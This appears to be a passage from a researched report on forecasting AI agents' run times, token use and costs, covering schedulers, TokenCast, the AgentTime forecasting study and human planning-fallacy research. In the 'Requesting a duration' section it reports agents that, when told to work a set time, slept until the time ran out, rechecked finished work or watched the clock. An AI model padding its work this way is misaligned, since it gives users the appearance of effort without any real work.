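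A task's description can also affect whether the agent succeeds. Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues (2026), in *Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents*, ran three models on 441 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified. When they removed suggested fixes from detailed reports, the agents solved significantly fewer bugs, but removing the steps to reproduce the bug made no significant difference. About 35% of all their runs failed, and 9.5% reached the limit of 75 steps. When failures are this common, a vague request can lengthen the tail of the duration distribution by causing more failures, and the factor of 1.34 between identical runs is probably too small.

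### From dollars to minutes

Smékal's dollar costs don't convert into minutes at a fixed rate. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Claude Opus 5 built the core of a business-management system at five effort levels. From low to maximum effort, cost rose from $1.00 to $4.79, a factor of 4.8, while clock time rose from 204 to 1,464 seconds, a factor of 7.2. On a second task, a drawing engine, cost rose by a factor of 2.3 and time by 3.2. Time probably rises faster because higher effort mainly adds output, which takes time to generate, while much of the cost is for input, which the model processes quickly. Higher effort doesn't always take longer, though. On the drawing engine, high effort took 1,914 seconds and medium took 2,242.

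Cost can also grow faster than time. Weinberger and Hozez found that runs where the agent repeatedly checked settled results cost 18 times the median of runs without such checks, but took only 3 times as long. Some of the cost difference may come from the harness, since Claude Code runs cost 5 to 30 times as much per solved task as runs in a lighter harness and used a larger share of their tool calls for tests.

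A team that wants to predict minutes can use the same four steps with logged run times in place of costs. One set of timings suggests that this could work. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a benchmark of agents that operate a computer through its screen, GPT-5.6 Luna's average task time rose from 145 seconds at low effort to 325 at high effort in Codex, and from 74 to 161 in a simpler harness. Tasks took about twice as long in Codex, but time rose by a factor of 2.2 in both harnesses. The factors were less similar from low to medium effort, at 1.3 in Codex and 1.6 in the simpler harness.

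Tool time makes this harder, because effort may not change how long each tool call takes. Suppose a low-effort run has 2 minutes of model time and 3 minutes of tests. If maximum effort multiplies the model time by 4.8 and the agent runs the same tests, the run takes 12.6 minutes, or 2.5 times as long. A task without slow tests would take 4.8 times as long. An average of the two multipliers would be wrong for both tasks, so it is better to predict model time from the probe and add tool time separately.

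## AgentDecarbonizer and TokenCast: estimating from task features and revising during the run

A probe run requires a full attempt at the task, whereas reading the request takes almost no compute and often shows how many files the agent must process and which tools it needs. In *AgentDecarbonizer*, Yan, Li and Liu (2026) built a scheduler that estimates run time from such features. The scheduler delays agent work until the electricity supply is cleaner, and it uses the estimate to ensure that the work still finishes by the user's deadline.

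The scheduler divides the time before the deadline into 15-minute slots and forecasts the carbon emitted per unit of electricity in each slot, on each of four power grids. If it expects a job to take 50 minutes, it reserves the four cleanest slots and pauses the agent between them. If the time left is shorter than the estimate, it runs the job at once. Overestimating the duration loses some of the carbon savings, but underestimating it can make the job miss its deadline, so Yan and colleagues aim for a cautious estimate.

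### From the request to a duration

The estimator is a small open-weight model, Gemma 4, which runs on the user's own computer. It works in four steps.

1. It reads the request and lists the features that affect run time, such as the inputs, the tools, the amount of outside work and the overall complexity. It also counts repeated items, so that summarising 50 papers doesn't look like summarising one.
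2. It splits the task into phases, such as searching, writing and checking.
3. It gives each phase a cautious duration.
4. It adds the durations.

The third step starts from typical agent step counts in published studies: about 14.7 for debugging code, 7.3 for finding information on the web, and 4 for producing strictly formatted output. The estimator adjusts these for complexity and assumes 267.6 tokens per step. At 74 tokens per second, the rate Yan and colleagues assume for GPT-5.4, a step takes about 3.6 seconds to generate, so a task with one phase of each kind (26 steps) would need about 94 seconds of generation.

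Real tasks take longer than that. In *WildClawBench*, Ding, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 5.8 minutes per task for GPT-5.4 on the tasks that Yan and colleagues later used. Much of the local model's estimate must therefore come from its allowances for tools, delays and retries, which rely more on judgement than on calculation.

### Sixty short tasks, six long workloads

WildClawBench has 60 tasks in six categories. The tasks include compiling a digest of more than 50 papers, cutting goal highlights from a 45-minute football match, and scheduling meetings by email. Each task has a time budget of 5 to 20 minutes. GPT-5.4 averaged 4.2 minutes on the text-only tasks and 8.0 on those with images, audio or video.

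Individual tasks varied widely around the averages. Yan and colleagues ran all 60 tasks with GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. Some of the simplest tasks needed no more than 8 model calls, while the longest needed 103. Token use ranged from 52,000 to 8.4 million per task. Run time depended largely on the number of calls, so the slowest task probably took more than ten times as long as the fastest.

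Most of these tasks fit inside a single 15-minute slot, which leaves little to schedule, so Yan and colleagues joined the tasks in each category into one long workload. They recorded one run of each of the six workloads and replayed the recordings in a simulator, with deadlines of 3, 6, 12 and 24 hours and start times at every hour of February 2026.

All six estimates were longer than the actual run times, and every workload met its deadline. The slack was larger for the shorter workloads. Yan and colleagues chart the estimates against the actual times but don't report the errors as numbers, so the size of the overestimates is unclear.

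With a 24-hour deadline, the scheduler cut estimated emissions by 57.9% compared with the average of running immediately on each of the four grids, and by 37.5% compared with starting immediately on whichever grid was cleanest at the time. With a 3-hour deadline, the cuts were 34.9% and 3.3%. Much of the gain came from moving work between grids, which the simulator assumes is possible but GPT-5.4's service did not allow. The savings were close to those of a scheduler that knew the true run times, partly because an error of a few minutes often doesn't change the number of 15-minute slots a task needs.

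The deadline result covers hundreds of start times, but every replay used the same six run times, so it is weaker evidence than it appears. If the true chance of a run exceeding its estimate were 39%, all six estimates would still be long enough about 5% of the time. The deadlines were also generous. At Ding and colleagues' average time per task, all 60 tasks would take just under six hours, or about one hour per workload.

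### Adding cautious estimates

Yan and colleagues don't say how likely a phase is to stay within its cautious duration. If each duration is a P90, adding them does not give the P90 of the whole task, because three independent phases rarely all run late together.

Take three independent phases, each with a mean of 10 minutes and a standard deviation of 3, and assume that durations follow a normal distribution. Each phase has a P90 of 13.8 minutes, and the three P90s add up to 41.5. The correct calculation adds the means but combines the standard deviations by their squares:

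P90 of the total = sum of means + 1.28 × √(sum of squared standard deviations)

This gives 30 + 1.28 × √27, or 36.7 minutes. The total has only a 1.3% chance of exceeding 41.5 minutes, so the sum of the P90s is nearly a P99. The gap widens with more phases:

| Independent phases | Sum of the P90s | P90 of the total | Chance of exceeding the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8 min | 13.8 min | 10% |
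| 3 | 41.5 min | 36.7 min | 1.3% |
| 10 | 138.4 min | 112.2 min | under 0.01% |

A scheduler with 15-minute slots would reserve 45 minutes for three phases under either method, but for ten phases it would reserve 150 minutes instead of 120.

This also makes the six overestimates weak evidence of how often the estimate for one task would be long enough. Each workload contained 6 to 12 unrelated tasks, each with its own phases, so adding cautious figures built in far more margin than a single task would get.

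The gap narrows when phases run late for the same reason. A slow model service, a large codebase or an early misunderstanding of the request can delay every phase. A busy machine similarly slows tools. In *Ask the Tool, Don't Guess*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replayed agents' commands and found that running other demanding programs on the machine made most of the commands several times slower. If the durations of the three phases have a correlation of 0.5, the P90 of the total rises to 39.4 minutes. If they are perfectly correlated, it reaches 41.5 minutes, which equals the sum of the phases' P90s.

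With a heavy tail, the sum of the phases' P90s can even be lower than the P90 of the total. Suppose each of three phases independently takes 10 minutes 95% of the time and 60 minutes the other 5%, when the agent gets stuck. Each phase has a P90 of 10 minutes, so the P90s add up to 30. But the chance that the agent gets stuck in at least one phase is 14%, so the P90 of the total is 80 minutes.

The mean durations of the phases add up to the mean total duration, whether or not the phases are correlated. The simplest way to estimate a percentile of the total is to time whole runs. If a team has to combine phases, it can simulate the total by drawing a duration for each phase from past records, adding them, and repeating this thousands of times. Drawing all the durations in each repetition from the same past run preserves any correlation between phases.

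### Revising from progress

During a run, AgentDecarbonizer replaces the original estimate with one based on progress. After each stretch of work, it estimates the fraction completed by comparing the plan with the phases completed, the tools called and the tokens generated. It then adjusts its estimate of the remaining time for the speed so far.

*EffGen* (2026), which describes a framework for agents built on small models, gives the plain version of this calculation:

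time left = time elapsed × (1 − fraction done) ÷ fraction done

At the same pace, a run that is 40% done after 20 minutes has 30 minutes left. Early in a run, this estimate is very sensitive to the fraction completed. After 6 minutes, a run that is 10% done has 54 minutes left, but one that is 20% done has only 24. EffGen therefore marks the time left as unknown until progress reaches 10%.

The fraction of work completed is also less reliable for an agent than for a file download, because the total can change. An agent that has completed four of five planned phases may find that the tests fail and that it needs three more phases. The formula would have forecast that the run was close to finishing just before the estimate had to rise.

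### Forecasting the rest of a run from its calls

*TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) forecasts how many more tokens a run will use from what has happened in it so far and from records of other runs, without using a stated fraction. The forecast comes from LightGBM, a standard statistical method that combines many small decision trees, rather than from a language model. Updating it after every call takes a total of about 33 milliseconds per run, while the median GPT-5.4 run on SWE-bench Verified takes 129 seconds.

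Because each model call takes the whole conversation so far as input, TokenCast describes any stretch of a run by three numbers: the number of calls, the growth in input length from start to end, and a residual. The residual is the number of tokens used beyond the number of calls multiplied by the input length at the start of the stretch.

cost = calls × starting input + residual

Suppose each call adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation and writes 500. Stretch A has four calls and starts with an input of 10,000 tokens, so stretch B, which follows it, starts at 18,000. Stretch B has three calls.

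| | Calls | Growth | Residual | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 8,000 | 14,000 | 54,000 |
| B | 3 | 6,000 | 7,500 | 61,500 |
| A followed by B | 7 | 14,000 | 45,500 | 115,500 |

The calls and the growth simply add. The residuals add up to only 21,500, and the missing 24,000 is B's three calls multiplied by A's growth of 8,000, because each call in B rereads everything that A added. The general rule is:

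combined residual = residual of A + residual of B + (calls in B × growth in A)

TokenCast forecasts the next stretch and the rest of the run separately and combines them by this rule. It also forecasts the total directly, and another model learns from past errors how to merge the direct and combined forecasts. On SWE-bench Verified, the direct forecast was more accurate before the run started, and the combined forecast was more accurate once calls had finished.

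The number of calls can greatly affect how many tokens a run uses. In one recorded run, Qwen3.8-27B was answering a question about a long document, and its first call had an input of 129,714 tokens. It worked out the answer in that call but failed to save it because the answer file already existed. TokenCast's forecast for the whole run rose from 526,000 tokens to 835,000, since every extra call would reread the document. The run ended after six calls and 787,465 tokens.

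### How the error changes during a run

Ouyang and colleagues trained and tested TokenCast on 11,712 runs of 240 tasks, with six models and four sets of tasks. They kept all the runs of a task together, so that no test task appeared in the training data. They compared it with three methods designed to predict the length of a single model response, with the median of past runs, and with the agent's own forecast, a method that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested for run times. These are the average errors for GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, with the error as a share of the average amount to be predicted:

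| | Before the run | After each call |
|---|---|---|
| Amount to be predicted | 475,600 tokens | 286,300 tokens |
| TokenCast | 144,000 (30%) | 80,000 (28%) |
| Best of the four other methods | 152,000 (32%) | 115,000 (40%) |
| Median of past runs | 179,000 (38%) | 130,000 (45%) |

TokenCast's error, measured in tokens, falls by 44% once the run is under way, mostly because less of the run remains. As a share of the tokens still to be used, the error barely improves, and for Qwen3.8-27B it rises from 31% to 34%. Calls already made reduce uncertainty about the total mainly because their token use is known.

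TokenCast's advantage over the other methods comes from revising its estimates during the run. Across all the models and sets of tasks, it was on average 2.2% worse than the best competing method before the run and 27.8% better after each call. This comparison is demanding because the best competing method varied from case to case.

TokenCast also gives ranges meant to contain the true figure 90% of the time. On tasks with many repeated runs, they did so 82% of the time before the run and 91% after each call, compared with 53% and 77% for the agents' own ranges. The ranges given before the run are therefore slightly too narrow for setting a deadline or budget.

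To test whether the forecasts are useful, Ouyang and colleagues replayed 288 GPT-5.4 runs under seven token budgets. They compared a fixed budget, which let each run continue until it finished or used up its tokens, with a controller that stopped a run as soon as TokenCast's forecast exceeded the budget. The controller used 21.3% fewer tokens on average and cut the average time per run from about 151 seconds to 123. The token saving was 34.6% under the tightest budget and 7.8% under the loosest. The same share of runs reached their recorded end under both methods, but the replay counted a run as complete whether or not it solved the task.

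The forecasts depend heavily on having records of similar work. Ouyang and colleagues trained TokenCast on runs in one harness and tested it in another, OpenHands. Its forecasts before the start were 4% worse than the median of past OpenHands runs, and its forecasts after each call were 4% better. When they trained it on OpenHands runs, the forecasts were 17% and 25% better, respectively. On kinds of task missing from its training data, its error after each call was 1.47 times that of the agents' own forecasts. Adding records of 20 tasks of the new kind reduced that ratio to 0.85.

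Even an accurate token forecast can give the wrong run time. GPT-5.4 fixed one bug in 21 calls, 243,371 tokens and 130 seconds. After the twelfth call, at 68.7 seconds, it had used 45% of the tokens. Projecting from that share gives a run of 153 seconds, even though it uses the exact final token count. Projecting from the number of calls, 12 of 21, gives 120 seconds, which is closer. For estimating run time, the most useful of TokenCast's three numbers is probably the forecast of remaining calls, combined with the time per call so far.

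### Elapsed time as evidence

In the Claude Code logs, a turn that has already run long usually has more time left than a new one. To see how much more, suppose that the run times of a mixed set of tasks are lognormal, with a median of 10 minutes and a geometric SD of 3:

| Time elapsed | Runs still going | Median time left | Mean time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 min | 100% | 10 min | 18 min |
| 10 min | 50% | 11 min | 22 min |
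| 30 min | 16% | 17 min | 32 min |
| 90 min | 2.3% | 32 min | 58 min |

The median time left comes from halving the share of runs still going. After 30 minutes 16% are still going, and that share falls to 8% at 47 minutes, so half of them need more than another 17 minutes. The mean is:

mean time left = mean × Φ(s − z) ÷ Φ(−z) − time elapsed

Here s is the log of the geometric SD, z is log(time elapsed ÷ median) ÷ s, and Φ(x) is the share of the standard normal distribution below x. At 30 minutes, z is 1 and the formula gives 18.3 × 0.539 ÷ 0.159 − 30, or about 32 minutes.

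The mean time left grows because short tasks finish and drop out, so a run still going at 30 minutes is probably a long task. This depends on durations varying widely across tasks. For repeats of one task, with the same median and a geometric SD of 1.34, the mean time left falls from 10.4 minutes at the start to 2.8 after 10 minutes and 2.4 after 13.4. If such a run reaches 30 minutes, which should happen about once in 11,000 runs, something has almost certainly gone wrong. Records of ordinary runs then no longer apply, and records of failed runs are a better guide.

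A team with a large log of past runs can estimate the time left without the formula, using only the runs that lasted longer than the current one has so far. Fewer past runs qualify as the current run goes on.

Some model-serving systems use a cruder rule and expect a tool call to last as long again as it already has. In the table, this is roughly right for the mean remaining time at 30 minutes, too short at 10 and too long at 90. The rule also always overestimates near the end of a call, because when a call is 90% complete, it forecasts another 90% of the call's total length although only 10% remains.

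Liu and colleagues found a similar weakness in estimates based on past tool calls when they compared several of them with progress reports from the tools themselves. Some tools already print their progress, and others will if the harness asks. During one software build, for example, the harness could count how many of the 66 files the compiler had reached. Halfway through a call, the median error was about a fifth of the call's length for the progress reports and a third for the best estimate from past calls. At 90% of the way through, it was under 10% for the progress reports and 80% for the estimate from past calls.

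Progress reports were most useful for long calls, which take up most tool time. In their own coding runs, Liu and colleagues could measure the remaining work for 48% of tool time and get a signal that the call was near its end for another 24%. For other calls, such as those to a remote service that responds only when it has finished, past durations and elapsed time are still the best guide.

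## AgentTime: asking agents how long they will take

The easiest way to estimate a run time is to ask the agent that will do the work, since this requires no past records, trial run or separate estimator. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko measured how accurate the answers are on AgentTime, a set of 222 tasks from 18 existing benchmarks. The tasks range from multiple-choice science questions to fine-tuning a small language model. The researchers tested Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, all at maximum thinking effort.

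Each agent read a task and gave a single estimate, in minutes, of how long it would take. In a separate session, the same agent did the task with no time limit or requested duration, while a timer outside its container recorded the run time.

| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Median natural run time | 13 min | 10 min | 6 min |
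| Forecasts that were too high | 63% | 66% | 83% |
| Typical error (factor) | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Average overestimate (factor) | 1.3 | 1.4 | 3 |
| Slope | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.89 |

The typical error measures how far estimates miss in either direction. In the average overestimate, high and low misses cancel out, so it shows only the overall tendency to estimate too high or too low.

### Steady bias and insensitivity to length

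A forecaster that always gives three times the true run time is easy to correct, because dividing by 3 fixes every forecast. One that gives the same answer for every task can't be corrected this way, because its answers carry no information about which tasks are long. To tell these faults apart, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko fitted a straight line to the logarithms:

log(forecast) = a + b × log(run time)

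The slope, b, measures how much forecasts grow with run time. At a slope of 1, a run that takes ten times as long gets a forecast ten times as long, even if every forecast is three times too high. At a slope of 0, the forecast doesn't depend on the run time. Fable and Sol both have a slope of 0.89, so a run that takes ten times as long gets a forecast 7.8 times as long (10^0.89). Astra's slope of 1.12 means the forecast is 13 times as long. The 95% intervals for Sol and Astra include 1, and Fable's ends at 0.99.

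All three agents can therefore tell long tasks from short ones across the set, and Sol's larger error is mostly a consistent overestimate. If Sol forecasts 15 minutes, dividing by 3 gives a corrected forecast of 5 minutes, close to Sol's median run time of 6 minutes.

Dividing by 3 still leaves Sol's forecasts inaccurate. If the errors are lognormal, a typical error of a factor of 3.8 and an average overestimate of a factor of 3 imply that the errors remaining after the correction have a geometric SD of about 3.3. (Under the same assumption, 82% of Sol's forecasts would be too high, close to the recorded 83%.) The correction would cut the typical error from 3.8 to about 2.6, roughly the same as Fable's uncorrected error. In Smékal's experiment with Kimi K3, a single trial run reduced the typical error in predicted cost to about 1.4.

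The scatter also gives a deadline. Applying the same arithmetic to a 15-minute forecast from each agent:

| 15-minute forecast from | Corrected forecast | Estimated P90 |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 12 min | 51 min |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 min | 55 min |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 min | 23 min |

With their raw forecasts as deadlines, Fable and Astra would each miss about a third, even though both usually overestimate. Sol would miss only 17%, because its bias toward overestimating leaves a safety margin.

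A team can work out its own correction by logging forecasts alongside actual run times. With 30 such pairs and this much scatter, the estimated bias would typically be within about 25% of the true bias. Dividing by a constant works best for ordinary forecasts. An extreme forecast, like Astra's 80 hours for one task, is more likely than most to be a mistake, so the corrected figure should also move some way towards the agent's usual run time.

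### What else the error contains

Each agent ran each task only once without a requested duration, so the measured forecast error includes the ordinary variation between repeated runs. If that variation has a geometric SD of 1.4, as it does for tokens on SWE-bench Verified, it accounts for about 8% of the log-scale variance in Sol's forecast errors. Removing it would lower the corrected error from 2.6 to about 2.5. AgentTime includes open-ended work that may vary more, but even a geometric SD of 2 would leave a typical error of 2.2.

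A bigger problem is that the prompt asks for a single figure without specifying which one. Durations are skewed, so an agent that honestly reports the mean gives a number above the median. If its uncertainty about a task has a geometric SD of 2.3, the mean is 1.4 times the median, which would account for all of Astra's average overestimate. Sol's factor of 3 would require a geometric SD of 4.4, so Sol is probably biased whichever figure it reports. Asking for a P50 and a P90 would remove the ambiguity.

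Agents don't know how fast they are being served, and the runs used a mix of subscriptions, direct connections to the models and a reselling service, OpenRouter. A correction factor therefore applies only to one way of serving the model. It also applies only to one effort setting. When Garikaparthi tested GPT-5 at four levels of reasoning effort, its median forecast was 7.8 times too high at minimal effort, 8.9 at low, 6.1 at medium and 3.8 at high. The overestimate shrank at medium and high effort because the responses took longer and so came closer to the forecasts. AgentTime's factors come from runs at maximum effort, so the overestimates could be considerably larger at lower settings.

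### A flat guess that looked accurate

Before building AgentTime, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ran a study on ProgramBench, in which an agent gets a compiled program and its documentation and must rebuild the program from scratch. They told each agent to print its time estimate as the first line of its output.

| | Mean forecast | Mean run time | Forecasts within a factor of 1.5 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
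| Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 99 min | 85 min | 64% | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 72 min | 17.5 min | 1% | 0.19 |

Both agents forecast about an hour and a half for nearly every task. Opus's forecasts were often close, and much more accurate than GPT-5.5's, because its runs happened to average 85 minutes while GPT-5.5 usually finished within 20. When Opus took less than 25 minutes, its forecasts were as far off as GPT-5.5's. For a program that took Opus ten times as long to rebuild, its forecast was only 1.7 times as long.

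The slopes on AgentTime are much closer to 1. Newer models may explain part of the difference, and so may the mix of tasks. Suppose an agent forecasts 2 minutes for every quiz question and 90 minutes for every programming task, when the quiz questions take about 1 minute and the programming tasks about 45 minutes. The slope over the combined set is close to 1, even though the agent can't tell a short programming task from a long one. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko report a single slope for each agent over all 222 tasks, which doesn't rule out this effect. If a team's tasks are all of one kind, forecasts will probably separate short tasks from long ones less well than the AgentTime slopes suggest.

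In a second ProgramBench study, Opus 5 and Sol forecast how long they would take from the task prompt alone, then with the program's documentation, and then with a sandbox where they could try things out. The extra information did not consistently reduce either model's error, and it made Sol predict longer times.

### Short tasks and misleading pairs

Garikaparthi had earlier tested forecasts on 68 much shorter tasks, such as writing a haiku or finding a bug, each completed in a single response that took 1–90 seconds. GPT-5's forecasts were 7.0 times too high on average and GPT-4o's were 4.4 times too high. Two small open-weight models tended to forecast too low, with median forecasts of 0.55 times the actual duration for OLMo3-7B and 0.78 times for Qwen3-8B. Neither model's forecasts correlated significantly with the actual durations. OLMo's forecasts were 1.8 times too high on easy tasks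 and 0.39 times the actual duration on very hard ones, as would happen if it guessed about the same duration for every task.

A scheduler may only need to know which of two tasks will take longer. When Garikaparthi drew pairs at random, the models ordered them almost perfectly, but many of those pairs differed in length by a factor of two to four. He then assembled 26 pairs that were harder to order. In 11 of them, the task labeled harder finished sooner. For example, the beginner's exercise FizzBuzz was labeled harder than swapping two variables but took 4.7 seconds, compared with 20.3. GPT-5 ordered only 2 of the 11 correctly, and random guessing would do at least that badly about 3% of the time.

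This shows that GPT-5 relies on how hard a task looks, but it's weaker evidence that GPT-5 can't order tasks by duration. Garikaparthi chose the pairs because difficulty was misleading, so any forecaster that uses difficulty would fail on them. The other three models scored close to chance. Four of the 11 pairs also differed in duration by less than 10%, and two runs of the same task often differ by more than that. Apparent difficulty seems to be a usable guide when one task takes several times longer than the other, and a poor one otherwise.

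The agentic part of the study has only six tasks per model. GPT-5 took 41 to 75 seconds per task, and its forecasts were 6 to 26 times too high. GPT-4o's forecasts for four of its runs were between 0.4 and 2 times the actual duration, but all four runs lasted between 609 and 616 seconds, which suggests that a ten-minute limit ended them. If so, these durations are censored and the true ratios may be lower.

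### Whose time the forecast reflects

One explanation for the overestimates is that models learn from text how long work takes people and apply those durations to themselves. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested this by changing one phrase in the question across 4,100 fresh sessions. Fable 5 forecast about four times as long for a skilled human professional as for itself, and Sol forecast about three times as long. Swapping "complete" for "finish" moved the forecasts by only about 10%, so sensitivity to wording doesn't explain the difference.

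The models adjust for being faster than people, but Sol seems not to adjust enough. Its forecast for itself is about a third of its forecast for a person, and on AgentTime its real run time is about a third of its forecast for itself. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different experiments. Both models adjusted more for larger tasks, forecasting no advantage over a person on short tasks and about a tenfold advantage on large ones. The gap was much larger for rebuilding LuaJIT, a fast implementation of the Lua programming language, where Fable 5 forecast 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 for a person.

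### Too many minutes, too few tokens

Agents that overestimate their time tend to underestimate their tokens. Bai and colleagues, who ran eight models on SWE-bench Verified four times, also had each model forecast its token use on all 500 tasks. Before forecasting, the agent could explore the code and run existing tests but not attempt a fix. It then estimated tokens separately for each phase of the work and for input and output.

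The forecasts were too low for every model. The highest correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens. Forecasts of input tokens barely rose even when actual use reached millions. Bai and colleagues also tested two models without the prompt's worked example, which ended in an estimate of about 1.27 million tokens and might have anchored the answers at a low figure. Without the example, the underestimates became worse and the correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21.

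These forecasts can also be expensive. For Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4, forecasting cost more than twice as much as doing the task, so running the task would have been cheaper and more informative. Forecasting cost 32% as much as the task for Sonnet 4.5 and under 6% for GPT-5.2, whose forecasts correlated moderately with the actual values.

An agent that counts each file it expects to read only once will badly underestimate its input, because every call sends the whole conversation again. This can't fully explain the low forecasts, since output forecasts were also too low, as were forecasts in a test that counted only fresh tokens. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs by five models in four settings: a box-pushing puzzle, a search task, SWE-bench and a simulated warehouse. They then replayed each run up to each step and asked the same model to give a range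 for the resources it still needed or to say that the task was now impossible. The resources were money, simulated weeks and storage space in the warehouse, and tokens in the other three settings. In all 20 combinations of model and setting, the ranges were too low more often than too high.

Underestimating tokens while overestimating minutes suggests that models assume they generate text more slowly than they do. Suppose an agent forecasts 10,000 output tokens and 12 minutes, which implies a speed of 14 tokens per second. If it then uses 15,000 tokens at 60 per second, generation takes about 4 minutes. This explanation is a guess, because the token and time studies used different models and tasks. If it's right, a team would do better to divide a corrected forecast of output tokens by the agent's measured speed than to ask the agent for minutes.

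### Ranges, and forecasts of failure

A range is more useful than a single figure only if it contains the true value about as often as its user expects. On SWE-bench, Lin and colleagues found that the ranges contained the actual number of remaining tokens from 6.5% of the time for Qwen3-235B to 44.3% for GPT-5.2 Instant. They then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to forecast its own token use on the puzzle. The share of its ranges that contained the true value rose from 10.5% to 47%, with the midpoint typically off by 28%.

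The scoring rule partly explains the low coverage. A range that misses the true figure scores 0. If the range contains it, the score falls in proportion to the range's width, to 0 when the range is as wide as the true figure. If remaining use varied as much as repeated runs on SWE-bench Verified, with a geometric SD of 1.4, a calibrated 90% range would run from 0.57 to 1.74 times the centre and would score 0 about two times in three. The best-scoring range would contain the true figure only about half the time, so a model that learns to maximise this score should end up near 50% coverage, which is too low for setting deadlines. Training on ranges 1,000 tokens wide pushed coverage above 90%, but the middle of the range was then typically off by 170%.

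Training also transferred badly, with models trained on one setting keeping only 17–36% of their score on another. Like the records that schedulers use, the skill seems to apply mostly to the kind of work it was learned on.

The forecasts of failure may be more useful for controlling run time, since failed runs produce much of the long tail. In runs that eventually failed, the models still forecast success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the tokens, and they usually first answered "impossible" in the last fifth of the run. Even so, stopping a run at the first "impossible" would have saved 28–64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, while lowering the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Lin and colleagues calculated this from recorded runs and did not include the overhead of asking at every step.

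### Estimates made after the run

An agent that has just finished a task has much more evidence of how long it takes. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked each agent how long its finished runs on 23 tasks had taken. The answers were almost exact when the agent had a tool that returned the elapsed time. Accuracy changed little when they removed that tool, then all tools, and then the harness, as long as the agent still had the transcript. Sol's answers from the replayed transcript were off by a typical factor of only 1.07.

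Without timestamps or other time cues in the transcript, the errors rose to a factor of 5.4 for Sol and about 2.6 for Fable and Astra. Ordinary transcripts contain many such cues. Test tools print how long they took, file listings show dates, and many agents searched their own transcripts for clock readings. The agents' accuracy comes from reading these cues, and there is little sign that they have an internal sense of time.

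The size of the jump is hard to interpret because the stripped transcripts also lacked the model's reasoning. Ten of the 23 tasks were science questions, where nearly all the work is reasoning, so their transcripts kept hardly any evidence of how long they took. Without those ten, the errors were 1.7 for Sol, 2.0 for Fable and 1.4 for Astra. An agent can evidently infer a good deal from the amount of work in a transcript, but so can a simple count of the transcript's events. In an earlier study of 200 runs per harness, that count had a correlation with run time of 0.91 in Claude Code and 0.52 in Codex, compared with 0.86 and 0.48 for the agents' own reports.

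The models Garikaparthi tested, which saw no timestamps, also did badly at estimating how long they had taken. GPT-4o estimated 42 seconds for responses that took 8. A team that logs run times should take them from the harness's timer, since an agent's own account is only as accurate as the clock readings it contains.

### Requesting a duration

A user who needs to know when an agent will stop can instead tell it how long to work. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko ended each prompt by asking the agent to work for a full stated period, from about a minute to 60 hours, and used three periods for each task. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of its runs, Sol in 39% and Fable in 4%. When the requested time was 16 times longer, Astra worked 12.1 times longer on the same task, Sol 5.0 times and Fable, which mostly took as long as the task needed, 1.9 times.

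Astra's run times typically differed from the requested times by a factor of 1.18, while its forecasts differed from its natural run times by a factor of 2.9. Requesting a duration from Astra therefore gives a much more predictable finishing time than asking it for a forecast. But a run that finishes on time isn't necessarily productive. Among 158 Astra runs with transcripts clear enough to classify, the agent slept until the time was up in 14 and re-checked earlier work in 74. On one science question, Fable had an answer about 20 seconds into a 75-second request, then kept checking the clock until the time had passed. For nearly two thirds of tasks, the score was the same at the longest request as at the shortest.

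Runs like these should stay out of a log of natural run times, because their durations reflect how long users asked agents to work and would skew later forecasts based on them.

### The human planning fallacy

People usually make the opposite mistake to the agents in AgentTime by underestimating how long their own tasks will take, even when they know that similar tasks ran late. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy. *Backward planning*, an article on ways to reduce the bias, cites evidence for it in personal, academic and work tasks.

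Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 students near the end of their honours theses when they would finish. On average, they forecast 33.9 days and took 55.5, or 1.6 times as long. The actual average is too low because it leaves out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Only 29.7% finished by their best estimate, and only 48.7% by the date they gave for everything going as badly as possible, so asking people for a pessimistic figure doesn't produce anything like a P90.

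The students' forecasts were biased but still had a correlation of 0.77 with their actual times, so they were good at predicting who would finish later. Dividing the forecasts by a constant would have helped, as it does for Sol, but the students' constant would be below 1.

The comparison with agents is limited because the students forecast a date and had other courses and commitments in the meantime. An agent works on one task without a break, so it can't underestimate such interruptions. A closer match may be Buehler and colleagues' finding that people overestimate how long *other* people will take. Observers don't know the other person's plans and rely more on how similar tasks have gone before. Agents forecasting their own run times similarly have general knowledge about tasks but no memory of their own speed.

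The students' optimism came from focusing on their plan for the task, and it disappeared in a later experiment when participants had to connect their forecasts to relevant past experience. AgentTime's prompt gives the agent no past run times. The closest test is a small one by Garikaparthi, who told GPT-5 how far off its forecast for one task had been. Its average overestimate fell from 13.2 times on the first five tasks to 2.3 times on five new ones. The tasks differed, so the feedback may not explain all of the improvement, and individual forecasts were still off by a factor of 2 to 4. Having software apply the correction is probably safer than relying on the model's arithmetic.

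## METR's human timings: how long a task takes a person

A time horizon is stated in human hours, so METR needs to know how long a person would take on every task it gives to agents. It gets most of these lengths by timing people it pays to do the tasks. For the first version of its tests, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The people were professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. METR generally gave them the same instructions and tools as the agents and asked them to finish as quickly as possible.

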